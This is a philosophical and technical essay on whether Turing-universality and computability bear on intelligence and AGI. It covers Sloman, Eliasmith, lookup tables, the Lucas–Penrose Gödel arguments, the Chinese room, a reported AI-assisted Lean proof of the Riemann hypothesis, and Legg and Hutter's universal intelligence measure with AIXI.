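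Their main example is how children learn the English past tense. Children first learn past forms as separate words, then apply the regular ending too widely (saying "goed", for example), and finally get both regular and irregular verbs right. The transitions are gradual, and a child may use several past forms of one verb in the same conversation. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had built a neural network that went through these stages without containing any explicit rules. A program with enough small, closely interacting rules could reproduce this behaviour. But as such a program grows, it gets harder to say what any single rule does, and the program ends up looking like an awkward description of the network.

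Derthick and Plaut still think universality matters, and argue that networks like Rumelhart and McClelland's are limited because they lack it. Such a network holds all its knowledge in a finite set of connections and has no separate memory for storing and working on new material. Derthick and Plaut expected a full theory of intelligence to need both networks, which carry out well-practised skills, and a flexible symbol system that directs them. On this view, universality gives intelligence flexibility, but proofs that language models are Turing-complete would not show what those models can do easily.

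### Sloman on architecture

The philosopher Aaron Sloman saw even less use for Turing machines in the study of minds. In *Beyond Turing Equivalence*, Sloman (1996) asks what "computation" would have to mean to explain intelligence without presupposing it. He argues that the only well-defined meaning available is whatever a Turing machine or a formal equivalent can generate, which is far too general. Many computations involve nothing mental, and some are not even processes. A mind has to be running on something, but a mathematician can define the complete sequence of a machine's states as an abstract object, like an infinite list of numbers, that exists without anything happening.

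Sloman starts instead from a system with several sub-states that can vary independently and affect one another. Some function like beliefs and others like desires. For example, a dog's thirst can grow while its information about the water bowl stays the same, and that information can change when someone moves the bowl, even if the dog is no thirstier. Together, the thirst and the information send the dog to the right room. A Turing machine could encode both in its single state, but its table would not show that they are separate or that they interact. Such parts can be connected in many ways, and Sloman wanted to classify these architectures, including any useful mechanisms that turn out not to be computational.

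Sloman (2002), in *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence*, supports this with history. Computers came out of two long traditions of machines, those that automate physical processes, such as looms, and those that operate on abstract things, such as calculators. The concepts that matter for AI are familiar to software engineers, but Turing's mathematics mostly leaves them out. One is the difference between ballistic and online control. A thrown dart can't be corrected after release, but someone carrying a full cup of tea across a room corrects the movement all the way. Others are the difference between a machine's need for energy and its need for information, and the various kinds of autonomy and self-awareness.

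On this view, brains need not be universal. Strict universality requires unlimited memory, which no animal has, and the ability to carry out any program, which a squirrel does not need. Sloman seems to disagree with Derthick and Plaut, but each side has a point. A system that cannot take in and use new facts and instructions is badly limited, and a large but finite memory is enough to overcome most of that limitation.

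Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, revive the argument by listing seven things that Turing machines lack: interaction with the outside world, several processes at once, processes that never end (as in an operating system), operation in real time, richer input, true randomness, and self-reflection. They compare the functions that Turing machines can compute to bricks, which can make very different houses even though they are all alike in the ways that matter for building. In their example about learning, a program that receives pictures in random order never experiences the consequences of its answers, whereas an animal that turns its head partly determines what it sees next.

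Petters and Jung grant that none of the seven features changes which functions a system can compute. This narrows their conclusion that computational accounts of the mind must go beyond what the Church–Turing thesis covers. An ordinary laptop already reacts to interruptions, runs many processes and keeps time by a clock, so their argument counts against describing minds as Turing machines but hardly at all against building them with digital computers.

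### Equivalent machines at different speeds

Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and neuroscientist, made a similar complaint about functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of its causal role, not its material. Functionalists often argue that minds are computational systems, that Turing machines can completely describe any computational system, and that minds therefore don't depend on their physical make-up. In *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, Eliasmith (2002) objects that "computational system" changes meaning partway through this argument. A Turing machine completely describes a computation, which is an abstract relation between inputs and outputs, but not the physical thing that carries it out, and brains are physical.

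Turing-equivalence does not account for speed. Eliasmith imagines two machines that compute the same function to decide whether an approaching object is a friend or a foe. One takes less than a second and the other nearly ten minutes. They are the same by the standard of Turing-equivalence, but if the object is a foe, the slow machine may be destroyed before it answers. Similarly, a machine that catches baseballs must go through the right states at the right times. Eliasmith concludes that a useful classification of minds must set limits on time and complexity.

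He also argues that Turing-equivalence is too easy to find in physical objects. Suppose engineers build the same simple adding machine twice, once in silicon and once with water pipes. Someone who found both devices without the plans could describe how their parts move in countless ways, and might never discover the four states the engineers had in mind. With so many possible descriptions, the same person might also match the water machine with a device built from a randomly chosen table.

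Chalmers partly answers this difficulty by requiring that a physical system's parts cause one another to change in the right pattern. This rules out most accidental matches. The friend-or-foe case is also weaker than it looks, because the slow machine is about six hundred times slower than the fast one, and a faster chip could make up that difference without any change to the program. Time becomes a deeper problem when no conceivable hardware could run the program fast enough.

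### A table of every conversation

The AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson argues in *Reductio ad Absurdum* (2013) that with unlimited time, a machine could solve any problem by searching through all the possibilities, so intelligence would be unnecessary. This is true of problems with finitely many candidate answers and a way to check them, but not of every problem, since the halting problem would remain unsolvable. Much of what we call intelligence consists of not having to search through everything. Pei Wang, another AI researcher, made the shortage of time and knowledge part of his definition of intelligence.

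Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need, makes this more exact. It mainly distinguishes requirements that grow polynomially with the size n of a problem, like n², from those that grow exponentially, like 2ⁿ. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) illustrates the distinction with a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. Church and Turing had shown that no procedure can determine, for every statement, whether it has a proof. Gödel asked instead whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This problem is computable, because a computer can try every string of up to n symbols. But for n = 1000 there are at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, about 10³⁰¹, and the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before any computer could check them all.

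Suppose two people type messages using 26 letters and a space, and stop after 1,000 characters. There are 27¹⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations, or about 10¹⁴³¹. Someone could, in principle, write a table listing what a sensible person would type next in every conversation. A machine that only looked up the conversation so far and copied out the reply would talk like a sensible person.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so such a table could not exist even if every atom stored an entry. A table covering just 56 characters, less than a line of print, would need more entries than there are atoms. Each extra character multiplies the number of entries by 27.

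Computability theory, however, does not distinguish the table from a program of reasonable size that gives the same replies. Any finite table defines a computable function, and the program would compute the same one. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) explains that a lookup table uses memory in place of computation, as people do on a small scale when they know a result by heart.

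Ned Block and Scott Aaronson drew different conclusions from tables like this one. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argued that a machine that merely retrieves replies would have no intelligence, however well it talked, because the people who wrote the replies would have done all the thinking. Two systems could therefore behave alike in every actual and possible situation but differ in intelligence because they process information differently. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The objection has some force against a table of typed messages, since replies written in advance can't refer to what has just happened in the room. A still larger table with entries for sights and sounds would overcome the objection.

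Aaronson was arguing against the physicist Roger Penrose, who had claimed from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that computers cannot do everything human mathematicians do. Aaronson generously allows 10²⁰ bits for the longest exchange anyone would need to judge whether the other party is conscious. The corresponding table is finite, so a computer could in principle use it to pass Turing's test, and any fundamental obstacle to passing must lie outside computability theory. A sceptic would have to claim that no program does much better than the table, so that every program able to pass would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

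Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for that claim. He adds that nobody would know how to prove it even if it were true, since in 2011 complexity theorists could not prove much better-defined conjectures. There is also good reason to doubt it, because people hold conversations with a brain of about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. If the brain is roughly an efficient computer, it does much better than the table.

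Efficiency may even matter to whether a machine has a mind. Several critics of John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a program that converses without understanding, have argued that a compact program would have to contain concepts and an ability to learn and reason, because nothing else could explain how it conversed using so little memory. Aaronson finds this reply interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. Still, the reply distinguishes an intelligent program from a lookup table, which the theory of computability does not.

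### Tractable minds, and whether machines can learn to be like them

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij turned such considerations into a test for theories of the mind. The tractable cognition thesis, which van Rooij set out in a 2008 paper of that name, holds that people's cognitive abilities are limited to what a system can compute with realistic resources. One could theorise, for example, that people form opinions by finding the most coherent combination of beliefs to accept. With 60 candidate beliefs there are 2⁶⁰ combinations, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 36 years. Unless there is a shortcut, the theory cannot be correct as it stands, however well it fits the results of small experiments.

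Van Rooij argued that many researchers were too strict in equating "tractable" with "solvable in polynomial time", because a problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases people meet. Suppose a host wants to remove at most 5 names from a list of 100 guests so that no two of the remaining guests quarrel. There are about 10³⁰ possible guest lists to check. But the host can take any quarrelling pair, try removing one of the two and then the other, and repeat this with the pairs that are left. After five removals there are at most 2⁵ = 32 possibilities, however long the guest list is. The running time grows exponentially only with the number of removals. Complexity theorists call such problems fixed-parameter tractable, and van Rooij proposed that human abilities fall into this class.

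The mathematician Gil Kalai had raised a different worry with Aaronson, that an efficient program that converses like a person might exist but take exponential resources to find. Van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claimed to prove something close to this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagined an engineer with ideal conditions, including perfect data about which behaviours people consider appropriate in which situations, and any learning method. The engineer has to find a program below a certain size that behaves appropriately more often than random guessing would, by a non-negligible margin. They concluded that no tractable method can do this, on the standard assumption that the problems complexity theorists believe to be intractable really are.

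The proof uses another problem, which we can call perfect-or-chance. We are given sample inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a guarantee that either a short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check (NP-hard). Now suppose the engineer has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. We give it the labelled samples as if the inputs were situations and the labels were behaviours, then test the resulting program on new samples. A perfect short program exists exactly when the resulting program beats chance. The method would therefore give a fast solution to a problem that almost certainly has none, so almost certainly no such method exists.

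Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, replied within months in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He disputes the proof's assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviours, meaning which pairs occur and how often. The proof requires a learning method that succeeds on every distribution one can sample from, including those that make perfect-or-chance hard. An engineer who wants human-like behaviour needs only a method that succeeds on the distribution people produce. When the proof uses labelled samples to stand in for human behaviour, it assumes that human behaviour is among the hard cases, which nobody has shown.

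Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as published. Almost nothing in the argument is specific to people, so if we replaced "human-like behaviour" with "reading handwritten digits", the same reasoning would show that machines cannot learn to read digits, which they have done for decades. Guerzhoy also describes two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like" to show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. It would also have to consider the inductive biases of actual learning systems, meaning the kinds of pattern they favour before seeing any data, since a bias that suits human behaviour could make learning it much easier.

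The theorem does hold for a learner that must cope with everything, and the failure of the proof doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn. Language models, which are trained largely on human-written text, are better evidence on that question. They respond appropriately across a huge range of situations far more often than random guessing would, which is the theorem's low standard for success. No finite performance can refute a theorem about how the required resources grow, but the models' performance makes it hard to believe that this growth rules out anything an engineer would want.

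### The universalists' reply

Defenders of universality can accept almost all of this, because they claimed that an intelligent program is possible, not that every universal machine would run it efficiently. Turing's guess that the imitation game would need 10⁹ binary digits shows that he had something very different from a giant table in mind. Eliasmith's slow machine would fail Newell and Simon's definition of general intelligent action, which includes limits on speed.

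They also have a positive argument for efficiency. A brain works in real time with a modest number of parts. If a computer can simulate each part efficiently, it can also simulate the whole brain efficiently, so an efficient program for human intelligence exists even if no one ever writes it. The premise about the parts could be false, but it is much easier to believe than the claim that no program is more efficient than the table.

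This defence creates a problem for Newell and Simon. A part-by-part simulation of a brain is the kind of organising that Derthick and Plaut's restriction forbids, because the symbols would only describe neurons and would not help explain how a person thinks. Turing and Deutsch can use the argument without this problem, since neither of them claimed that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols, but it gives them no method for finding the program. Evolution did find such a program, through a search that took hundreds of millions of years and involved an enormous number of animals.

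## The view that human thought is more than computation

The critics of universality in the last section mostly accept that some program would be enough for human intelligence. The philosopher John Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that no program would be enough, because mathematicians can do something that no Turing machine can. Roger Penrose later defended the same conclusion in two books. Searle (1980) objected instead, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, that a program might do everything people do and still understand nothing. If any of these arguments works, a Turing machine lacks something that more time, more memory or better organisation would not supply.

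### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts the sentence. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its Gödel sentence, which makes the sentence true.

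Lucas used this result against mechanists, people who think that the mind is a machine. The argument has six steps:

1. A mechanist proposes a particular machine as a complete model of the human mind. It must be able to produce truths of arithmetic, since people can.
2. The machine has a definite number of initial assumptions and types of operation. We can write these down as axioms and rules, so whatever the machine can produce as true is a theorem of some formal system, S.
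3. If S is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence, so the machine cannot produce that sentence as true.
4. We can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
5. The mind can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the mind.
6. The same reasoning applies to every other machine.

Lucas compares this to a game in which the mechanist moves first. The mechanist may add the machine's unprovable Gödel sentence as an axiom, but that creates a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Adding a rule that generates Gödel sentences forever doesn't help either, because the machine with that rule is still a definite system, and Gödel's method applies to it too.

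Turing had already objected in 1950 that this is a petty triumph over one machine, and that nobody could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas answers that the question is whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better, so one difference is enough. He grants that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect.

### Can we know that the system is consistent?

Step 4 is the weak point, because Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* S is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. S can prove this conditional itself. To conclude that the sentence is true, we would have to know that S is consistent. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

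Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, argues that if our reasoning were a formal system F that proves only truths (a *sound* system), we would be unable to see that F is consistent. This would not be surprising, because F might be as complicated as a brain. Suppose a mechanist gives a mathematician a billion-line program and tells her that it models her own reasoning. She might construct its Gödel sentence by following a recipe. But before she could assert the sentence, she would have to know that the program never leads to a contradiction, and she is unlikely to learn this by reading it. Without that knowledge she, like the program, would be unable to establish that the sentence is true.

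The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that the system might even be too complex for us to construct its Gödel sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They could help us write the sentence down, but that wouldn't by itself tell us that the system is consistent.

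Lucas anticipated the worry about consistency. People contradict themselves, but they withdraw one of the statements when they notice. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, while people are selective about what they assert, so he considers us fallible rather than inconsistent. He adds that we have to assume our own consistency if we are to think at all. These are good reasons for a working assumption, but his argument requires knowing that a specific program is consistent. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense ways of thinking, turned out to be inconsistent.

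In 1962, C. H. Whiteley offered a human counterpart to the Gödel sentence: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but nobody would conclude that other people have a superior kind of mind.

### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). One of his versions uses Turing's halting problem instead of Gödel's theorem. Lucas (2003) concedes in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that Turing's result is easier to prove and applies more directly to Turing machines.

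Suppose mathematicians use a sound procedure A to establish that programs run forever. Given a program and an input, A halts only if the program never halts on that input. We can number all the programs in a list. Running A on program n with input n is itself a program that takes one number, n, so it is somewhere on the list, say at number k. Running program k on input k is therefore the same computation as running A on program k with input k. If this computation halted, A would have established that it never halts, which is impossible. So it never halts, and we have just proved this even though A cannot establish it.

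Like Lucas's argument, the proof works only if we know that A is sound. Penrose argued that we would know, because mathematicians' reasoning must reduce to axioms and rules that they find obvious. Chalmers objected that a simulated brain or a neural network contains no list of such axioms and rules. We can convert any program into axioms and rules that give the same results, but they may be as complicated as the program and no easier to check.

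The 1994 book also contains a subtler argument, which nobody has to inspect a system to use. In Chalmers's summary, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose I know that a formal system F captures my reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound. F′, which is F plus the true statement "I am F", must be sound too.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence.
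5. But I am now equivalent to F′, because I reason as F does and know that I am F.
6. So I both can and cannot establish the sentence, and the supposition must be false.

Penrose (1996) answered critics of the book and claimed a stronger result, which requires the reasoner only to *suppose* "I am F", not to know it.

Chalmers considers this much better than the earlier arguments, but attributes the contradiction to step 2. Being certain of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction, whether or not one is a computer. For example, a sentence G could mean "I do not believe G". If I believed G, I would know that I believed it, and my beliefs would contradict each other. I am certain that they don't, so I conclude that I do not believe G. But that is what G means, so I now believe G and have contradicted myself.

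Penrose replied that the paradox disappears if the reasoner is certain only of statements that a particular computation never halts. G is not a statement of that form. An imaginary reasoner that was right about every such statement could consistently trust itself.

This does answer the paradox, but the argument still assumes that mathematicians know with certainty that their methods are never wrong about halting. A sound machine could not know this about its own methods, so whether people know it is the point in dispute. Mathematicians do make mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found an error in it 11 years later. Penrose regards such mistakes as correctable, and thinks that mathematicians judge them against an ideal that no computation captures. But a fallible machine could also correct its mistakes, and neither the machine nor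 the mathematicians could prove that every mistake will be found.

Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believes that Gödel rejected the second possibility, but the theorem does not rule out either one.

### The Chinese room

Searle's argument is about understanding rather than halting or consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an English speaker who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions for manipulating them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols by their shapes and follows the instructions to pass back good answers, but he has no idea what any of it means. A computer running the same instructions as a program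 does nothing more than he does, so Searle concludes that running the program is not enough for understanding.

Searle used programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale as his example, but he meant the argument to apply to any Turing-machine simulation of mental phenomena, no matter how fast the computer or how good the program.

The Chinese room argument is about understanding, not performance. It assumes the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, so the room could pass Turing's imitation game. Someone who defines AGI by what a machine can do could accept every step and still expect to see AGI. The argument matters to people whose definition requires the machine to understand what it is doing.

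The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system, much as a processor is one part of a computer, and that the whole system, including the book and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system but still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

This answer isn't conclusive. Suppose someone asks the man, in Chinese, what his favourite food is. Depending on the program, the reply might be "dumplings", even if he hates dumplings, and he couldn't say afterwards what he had been asked. There seem to be two sets of preferences and memories in one head, and his ignorance of Chinese is evidence about only one of them. That doesn't prove that the other set comes with any understanding, but Searle's thought experiment can't rule it out.

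Searle held that intentionality, the property of being about something, is a product of causal features of the brain. He did not think that understanding needs a soul, but he concluded that an artificial mind would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers. In his view, a program alone does not do that, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. In *Will AI Succeed?*, the philosopher and AI researcher William Rapaport (2022) points out that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A computer programmed to write music in the style of Bach really does write music. Much of the disagreement is about whether understanding is like rain or like music in this respect. Chalmers's thesis that the right causal structure is enough for a mind implies that it is like music.

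### Computation beyond Turing machines

If Lucas and Penrose are right, the brain does something that no Turing machine can do. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't rule this out, since it covers only what a person can calculate by following rules.

One of Copeland's examples of a task beyond Turing machines is a function that returns 1 if two numbers are equal and 0 if they are not. Each number is given as a program that prints its digits one by one, so the input is finite. A Turing machine that compares the digits will usually detect a difference if there is one, but if the numbers are equal, it may go on comparing forever. No program gets the answer right in every case, so a physical device that always did would compute more than a Turing machine.

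It is hard to say what would count as evidence that a device can compute more than a Turing machine. Suppose engineers had a box that was supposed to tell them whether any program halts. They could confirm an answer of "halts" by running the program until it stopped, but they could confirm "never halts" only if they had a proof. Even a million confirmed answers wouldn't show that the box could do more than a Turing machine, because an ordinary program can reproduce any finite list of answers.

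The same difficulty arises for people. One of Lucas's critics, D. Boyer, noted in 1983 that a human being's total output is finite, so a machine could reproduce it. Lucas replied, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that everything a living person *could* still do matters, not the record left at the end. His reply is reasonable, but it means that behaviour alone can't establish that human thought is more than computation.

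Convincing evidence would therefore have to come largely from physics. It would require a well-tested theory in which some process has uncomputable results, and experiments showing that a device or a neuron uses that process reliably despite noise. Penrose proposed quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and expected that explaining them would require new physics. The vision scientist Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm, and its proteins too floppy, for quantum effects to be easy to find. Even finding them would not be enough, because quantum computers compute only functions that Turing machines can compute. The effect would have to go beyond known quantum theory, and nobody has found such an effect.

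### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion without relying on Gödel or new physics in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument. They claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do. They argue that the brain is a complex system, that no mathematical model can predict complex systems well enough, and that AGI is therefore impossible.

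Landgrebe and Smith give two main reasons why prediction fails. The behaviour of a complex system depends on much more of its past than the last step or two, and averaging over space and time loses information about the system. In conversation, for example, a remark can depend on a joke from last year, and speakers keep changing how they use words. They conclude that there is no distribution from which engineers could sample adequate training material for language.

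Rapaport replies that this shows at most a practical limit of present methods. Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems do not fit "any known type of mathematical model", but they would need to show that no other type is possible. He also notes that the complex-systems experts they cite call such systems algorithmic.

Rapaport also rejects the demand for emulation. Emulating a system means going through the same steps, while simulating it, in his sense, means only producing the same results from the same inputs. AGI needs at most simulation, and it doesn't have to match any particular person, since human abilities vary. It doesn't have to be perfect either. Human drivers aren't as reliable as a mathematical proof, which is the standard Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to meet.

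This seems right, and it resembles Turing's reply about the differential analyser. A computer model of a double pendulum soon diverges from any real one, but it still swings like a double pendulum. Language models have also learned to hold conversations from samples of text, which counts against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that such samples could not be adequate training material.

Rapaport (2022) argues more generally that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, because computability is a mathematical notion. No such argument is generally accepted, unlike the proof that the halting problem is not computable. Rapaport is probably too strict, since a discovery about neurons of the sort Penrose hoped for could also show that part of cognition is not computable. The lack of an accepted proof does not show that cognition *is* computable,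 but it does mean that anyone who calls AGI impossible in principle is relying on a disputed premise.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

People who doubt that thought is computation often also expect machines to lack mathematical insight in practice. That expectation was tested on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

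The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

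This is strong evidence against the practical claim. Trying combinations of symbols would not produce 17 million correct lines, so something must have guided the search. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge also worked on the proof, so it is hard to say how much of the guidance came from Claude. But Williams notes other successes by AI models. OpenAI's models had settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May and the Navier–Stokes problem about fluids in September, and the company released 706 significant results in October.

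Williams also says this ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object instead that a proof should give people insight and this one has not. Mathematicians have yet to work out what new ideas it contains. But their objection is about what readers have gained so far, and a proof can depend on a new idea before anyone has explained it.

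The result also weakens one of Penrose's supporting arguments. Penrose found it extremely hard to see how natural selection or deliberate construction could produce an algorithm sophisticated enough to match mathematicians' judgement about which computations never halt. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a program which searches for a counterexample, and halts only if it finds one, will never halt. Training has now produced a program that can help settle a very hard case of this kind.

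According to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof therefore lies inside one fixed formal system, so it does not affect Lucas's Gödel argument, which is about a sentence that such a system can never prove. Lucas had allowed that machines might be far better than people at everything else.

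The problem with step 4 of Lucas's argument also arose in the checking. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, but the Lean and Mathlib communities describe this guarantee as relative to set theory. Mathematicians can step outside Lean's logic to confirm that it is sound, as Lucas said a mind could, but they rely on set theory to do so. Any proof they have that set theory is consistent assumes something at least as strong.

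## Intelligence defined as performance in every computable environment

Lucas and Searle measured machines against something that people have, whereas Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply equally to people, flies, robots and programs. Their measure, universal intelligence, also relies on Turing's theory, but they use the theory to specify the situations in which an agent has to do well. The measure doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent.

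### From ten definitions to one formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started with ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists, and checked their conclusion against other definitions from their large online collection. One of the ten defines intelligence as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and another as the ability to adapt to relatively new situations in life. Nearly all of them involve someone pursuing a goal, with more or less success, in surroundings that they don't fully know. Legg and Hutter condensed this into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They left out reasoning, planning and other particular abilities because they regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, which may include some that people don't have.

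To make this exact, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The reward conveys the goal to the agent without language, much as a treat does for a dog.

One of their examples is a guessing game. In each round someone tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many will land heads. Suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so the total never exceeds 1. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses "one" is right half the time and can expect a total of 0.5. An agent that picks 0, 1 or 2 at random can expect about 0.33. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

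An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every computable environment, added up with a weight for each:

```
Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of  2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history |
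| E | All environments whose probabilities a Turing machine can compute and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The Kolmogorov complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of agent π |

Kolmogorov complexity, K, depends on which machine runs the programs. Legg and Hutter choose one universal machine and call it the reference machine. On any ordinary machine, a string of a trillion zeros has low K because a short loop can print it. Most irregular strings of that length have no program much shorter than themselves.

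Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but then it gives 58, which would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test. With this weighting, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average.

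A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. If an environment has thousands of intricate rules but gives the full reward whatever the agent does, every agent succeeds in it.

### A specialist and a generalist

"Universal" describes the range of environments, not the agent. The measure applies to the agent together with its program, so a Turing-complete computer can score almost nothing. If its program always repeats the same action, it earns rewards only in environments that reward that action, and a program designed to avoid rewards will do even worse.

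In a simple example, the sum covers only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long. A specialist earns the full reward in A and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Length of program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
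| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores 1/4, or 0.25, slightly more than the generalist, which scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.244. If we swap the weights of A and C, the specialist's score falls to 1/32, or about 0.031, while the generalist's stays the same.

Success in a single environment usually adds very little to an agent's score, because the measure covers infinitely many. Chess has a small weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. Deep Blue can't do anything else, so *Universal Intelligence* gives it a very low score, below that of a simple learner that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. A learner that also looks ahead scores higher still. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom brings a small reward at every step. Climbing brings no reward, but sliding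 down on the next step brings a larger one. Over two steps, climbing and sliding bring about five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that considers only its next reward will usually stay at the bottom.

The measure ignores how much time and memory the agent uses, which many critics of universality wanted a theory of intelligence to include. Legg and Hutter reply that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They accept that even a gigantic table of ready-made responses would be intelligent if it did well in enough environments. The measure favours agents that learn from little experience, since slow learners miss early rewards, but it gives efficient learning less weight than François Chollet's later definition, which makes it the main criterion.

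### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this sum and called it AIXI. It starts by assigning every computable environment a probability proportional to its weight. After each observation and reward, it revises these probabilities, then works out which action has the highest expected total reward.

Suppose again that there are only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and that each has a left and a right button. In the first, the left button always gives a reward, and in the second, the right button always does. In the third, the rewarded button alternates, starting with right. The weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 correspond to probabilities of roughly 62, 31 and 8 per cent, so AIXI presses left. If it gets no reward, it rules out the first environment, and the other two now have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. AIXI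 therefore presses right. If it gets no reward again, only the alternating environment is possible.

No computer can run the full version. To know that an environment's shortest program has 50 bits, one must rule out every shorter program. Some of those may still be running, and because of the halting problem, no general method can tell which will ever finish. Even if all the values of K were known, there would be far too many possible futures to examine.

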